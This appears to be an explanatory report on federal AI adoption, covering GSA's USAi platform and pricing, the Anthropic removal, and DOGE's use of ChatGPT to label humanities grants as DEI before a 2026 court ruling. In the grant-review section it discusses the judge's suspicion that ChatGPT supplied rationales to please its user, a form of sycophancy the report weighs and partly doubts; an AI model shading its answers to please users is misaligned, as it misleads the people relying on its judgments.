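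GSA says the API's models run in environments authorised under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. Agencies can use the API to process large amounts of data and to build AI into automated systems that run without a person writing each prompt, according to another FedTech (2025) article. The FedRAMP authorisation covers where the data goes, but each agency still has to decide which records it may lawfully use this way.

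404 Media had written in June that Shedd wanted AI tools that the rest of government "will be required to use". Instead, agencies had to request access to USAi, and ten months after its launch only a minority had joined.

### USAi in 2026

According to MeriTalk, GSA deputy administrator Michael Lynch said that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. GSA had described the service as a six-month trial, which would have ended in February, but it was still free in June.

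President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 27 February GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic, one of the platform's main suppliers, from USAi and from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that agencies can buy from. On 26 March a federal court in California paused the directive with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. GSA then withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's models, including in GSA chat.

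An agency using USAi could switch to another company's model in the meantime, an advantage of a shared API. But the shared platform also made the removal easier, since GSA could withdraw a model from every participating agency at once. Agencies that had tested their software with Claude would have had to check that it still worked with a replacement.

GSA ended the free service in September 2026. Agencies now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, meaning that GSA also charges them what the models cost to run. GSA did not give FedScoop specific prices and said on its Partnerships page that the rates were still being worked out.

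GSA justifies charging for the platform by saying it saves other agencies time. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, said in October that GSA handled "most of the boring work" of buying and testing models, and that agencies could avoid security approvals that take months. He also said GSA was moving from small pilots to wider operational use, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Small agencies probably benefit most because they have fewer people to run their own approvals. A large department with its own AI contracts may see less reason to pay the fee.

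The AI companies were changing their prices at the same time. Anthropic had been offering agencies Claude for $1 per user. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported that on 27 October GSA announced a new deal with a 40% discount on charges based on how much text a model processes, following a similar change by OpenAI. An analyst at the research firm Forrester warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost under such pricing. That could happen at GSA, where 2% of employees used the chatbot daily and most of the rest hardly used it, according to the agency's 2025 logs.

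Agencies pay largely by usage, which answers the senators' question about pricing. Their worry about free trials was also reasonable, because an agency that built its work around the free platform must now pay GSA or move that work elsewhere. An agency on USAi can, however, switch between models, so it depends less on any one AI company.

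## How the concerns compare with later evidence

GSA employees worried in 2025 that AI might recommend cutting things the government needed. The best-documented case of DOGE using AI to make cuts comes from another agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities. In early April 2025 DOGE ended more than 1,400 of the endowment's grants, worth over $100 million. For many of them, it had asked ChatGPT whether the grant had anything to do with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Scholarly associations and writers sued, and they won in May 2026.

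### How DOGE chose the humanities grants

Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the review. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (2026), one of the groups that sued, both were formally GSA employees, and Fox was a senior adviser to Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's acting head. The federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) noted in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had worked in government or managed grants before.

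President Trump had ordered agencies to end DEI programs and grants as far as the law allowed, so the endowment's own staff had already reviewed the grants made under President Biden. They rated each one high, medium or low for its connection to DEI and related subjects, or "N/A" if they saw none. DOGE received their spreadsheet on 13 March.

Fox then submitted 1,162 descriptions of the N/A grants to ChatGPT, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He used the same prompt for each, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a "Yes" or "No" and a brief explanation, in less than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how the model understood the term. ChatGPT received only the short descriptions from the spreadsheet, and neither man read the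 grant applications.

One of the grants would have paid the Boston Symphony Orchestra to digitise fragile tapes of Boston Pops concerts that were broadcast between 1958 and 1979. ChatGPT's explanation was that preserving the recordings "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion by sharing valuable cultural heritage". DOGE labelled the grant DEI and ended it. By that reasoning, almost everything the endowment pays for would count as DEI, since sharing cultural heritage is much of its job.

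The prompt made this kind of mistake likely. The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection could count. ChatGPT also had to give its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation may only have justified an answer it had already given. The character limit left little room to express doubt, although the sentence about the Boston tapes exceeded it at 135 characters.

McMahon suspected another cause, that ChatGPT may have inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to end grants and supplied them to please the user. Chatbots tend to agree with the people using them, but this explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because roughly 400 grants had no DEI label from either the staff or ChatGPT, so the model must have answered "No" several hundred times. The vague question explains the errors at least as well.

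Fox combined ChatGPT's "Yes" answers with the grants that staff had rated as connected to DEI into a list of 1,057, more than ChatGPT alone had flagged. He and Cavanaugh then presumed that the remaining 400 or so were wasteful too, unless a grant fitted the new administration's priorities. They ended 1,477 grants and spared only about 40 from the Biden era, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

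More than a quarter of the grants that DOGE ended had no DEI label, so ChatGPT's labelling can't explain every cancellation. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". DOGE might well have ended many of the mislabelled grants anyway, but Cavanaugh confirmed that no grant related to DEI could go on the list to keep, so the label removed any chance they had.

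McDonald wrote to Fox on 1 April that grant funding should continue wherever the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE then sent the termination notices from an outside email address, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the rationales, and he later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

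### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon found the cuts unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment because DOGE had withdrawn grants over the views it thought they expressed. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had singled out projects for dealing with race, ethnicity or sex, as the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) explains. And Congress had never given DOGE power over the endowment's grants.

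The government had argued that the cuts were a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). It also suggested that if grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it.

McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations and blames the AI that wrote them. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale, although he had described its answers as an "intermediary step", which suggests that he then made up his own mind.

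The cuts would have been unlawful even if Fox had read every application himself instead of using AI, because DOGE had no authority over the grants and ending them for their views violated the First Amendment. McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether the classifications made sense. Under her ruling, agencies can still use AI to review grants, but the output counts as the government's own once officials act on it. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive, though a district court's decision does not bind them.

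McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from using them as grounds to spend the funds elsewhere. She did not order immediate payment or decide whether the government owed anyone money under a grant agreement. People seeking money under a federal contract generally have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims. The endowment can still end individual grants for lawful reasons.

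The endowment had begun restoring grants by the end of June, according to the Free Speech Center. The government appealed on 6 July. The American Council of Learned Societies told grantees to keep filing their reinstatement papers before the 13 July deadline, because the government had to comply with the ruling during the appeal. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the case as being before the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit.

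### The documents and the deposition videos

This evidence is stronger than most of what 404 Media had in 2025, because the officials testified under oath and the plaintiffs obtained the spreadsheets. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered a fuller search. She concluded that the government had wrongly told the court that the first batch was complete. A termination notice quoted in her ruling cited the president's agenda but did not mention AI, so grantees could not have learned from it how DOGE had chosen them.

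The American Council of Learned Societies and two other associations published many of the documents when they asked for judgment on 6 March 2026. The Modern Language Association, one of the associations, posted videos of the depositions on YouTube. 404 Media covered six hours of the testimony, and clips spread widely, especially one in which Fox was largely unable to define DEI.

The government asked McMahon to have the videos removed, saying Fox had received death threats. She ordered the plaintiffs to "claw back" the recordings and denied their emergency motion the same day, according to 404 Media's *DOGE Deposition Videos Taken Down After Judge Order and Widespread Mockery*. On 23 March she allowed the videos back online. She said the depositions were about "public officials acting in their official capacities", as quoted in Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for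 the Humanities* (2026). The removal probably did little to limit what the public knew, because the clips had already gone viral.

404 Media's *Judge Allows DOGE Deposition Videos Back Online* reported that the two men had admitted using ChatGPT to filter contracts by words such as "Black" and "homosexual" but not "white". This seems to merge two separate steps. According to the court record, Fox ran his own keyword search of grants, not contracts, before he first met the endowment's leaders. He sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". He says he later discarded this list, although the plaintiffs point out that he emailed it to himself on 3 April. The ChatGPT prompt asked about DEI and contained no list of words. Because Fox chose the keywords himself, any bias in that list was his and not the model's.

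### From grants to GSA's contracts

The case supports the employees' fear about contracts. At the endowment, ChatGPT judged each grant by a short description, which contains even less information than the full text of a contract. The people who should have caught the errors either didn't check for them or had no power to act. GSA also had a connection to the case, since DOGE's team for small agencies was based there.

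But the case doesn't test GSA's own tools, because Fox used ChatGPT, while GSAi ran models from Anthropic and Meta at the time. Shedd and his proposed store of contracts play no part in McMahon's account of the review. Her examples can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's error rate, because she chose them to illustrate the problem and not at random.

A better model might have spared the Boston tapes, but it would still have been given only a vague question and a one-paragraph description. The case is more useful for judging GSA's rule that employees should not make official decisions with GSAi. Fox could have said that he was following such a rule, since he treated ChatGPT's answers as a step towards a decision. The rule protects people only if somebody checks the answers and is willing to overrule them.

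### Security flaws and replaced staff

There is much less evidence for two of the employees' other fears. One was that AI coding agents would introduce security flaws into government software. Neither the humanities case nor GSA's 2025 evaluation of its chatbot documents such a flaw, but the first involved no AI-written code and the second measured only use and opinions. The lack of documented flaws offers little reassurance, because an agency that fixes one may never disclose whether a person or AI wrote the faulty code.

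Neither source shows AI taking over the work of employees who lost their jobs. In 2025, McMahon dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about staff reductions at the endowment, so her final ruling did not examine them.

The humanities case does show a different kind of replacement, in which ChatGPT didn't take anyone's job but helped people with no background in the humanities bypass those who had one. The endowment's applications normally went through panels of experts, then its staff, an advisory council and the chairperson. Two men at DOGE used ChatGPT to undo most of that work in about three weeks.

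### Chatbots at the health department and the Pentagon

Other departments were giving their staff chatbots for ordinary office work. The email that 404 Media saw in September 2025 told health department employees that they could enter most internal data into ChatGPT, including sensitive procurement data and routine "non-sensitive" personal information. They could not enter Social Security numbers, bank account numbers or classified material, among other things. These rules were far more permissive than those in GSA's March memo on GSAi.

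The looser rule makes a chatbot more useful because staff can ask about their actual work. But as 404 Media pointed out, the email did not explain what counted as non-sensitive. An employee's name and office phone number are probably harmless, but a patient's name beside the name of a clinic could reveal an illness. The health department handles both kinds of information, and employees had to judge the cases in between for themselves.

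The same email advised staff to be sceptical of what they read, treat ChatGPT's answers as suggestions and consult original sources before any significant decision. Fox and Cavanaugh had done none of this at the endowment six months earlier, though probably not for lack of good advice. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally acted quickly so that government employees could not stall, and checking hundreds of applications would have taken time.

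Hegseth said in December 2025 that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil would make the military "more lethal". Most of the tasks that he and Google described were more mundane, such as researching a subject, formatting documents, summarising policy handbooks and drawing up compliance checklists. Help with these could save time in any large office. Hegseth also mentioned analysing video and images, which has a clearer military use. His rhetoric is weak evidence of how dangerous or valuable the tool is.

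### Whether DOGE made adoption harder

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2026 that DOGE had made it harder for the government to adopt AI, both by cutting staff and by presenting AI as a way to shrink the workforce.

The first part is convincing for GSA, because an agency needs people to buy, test and secure AI tools, and GSA's central IT office had lost a large share of its staff. The second part is plausible, because employees who expect to lose their jobs to AI have little reason to show a manager how much of their work it can do.

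The administration can point to how quickly access to AI tools grew. The health department and the Pentagon made chatbots available across their workforces within a year of Trump's return to office, and GSA offered USAi to all agencies. Officials said the tools would ease the burden of paperwork.

Although GSA's staff had access to its chatbot, most did not try it in the first weeks. The main barriers in GSA's survey concerned the quality of the answers, not fear for jobs, which counts somewhat against Brookings's concern. But employees who had just watched colleagues lose their jobs might not have admitted to that fear when their employer asked. Comparing AI use at agencies that DOGE cut deeply with use at agencies that it mostly left alone would be a better test.
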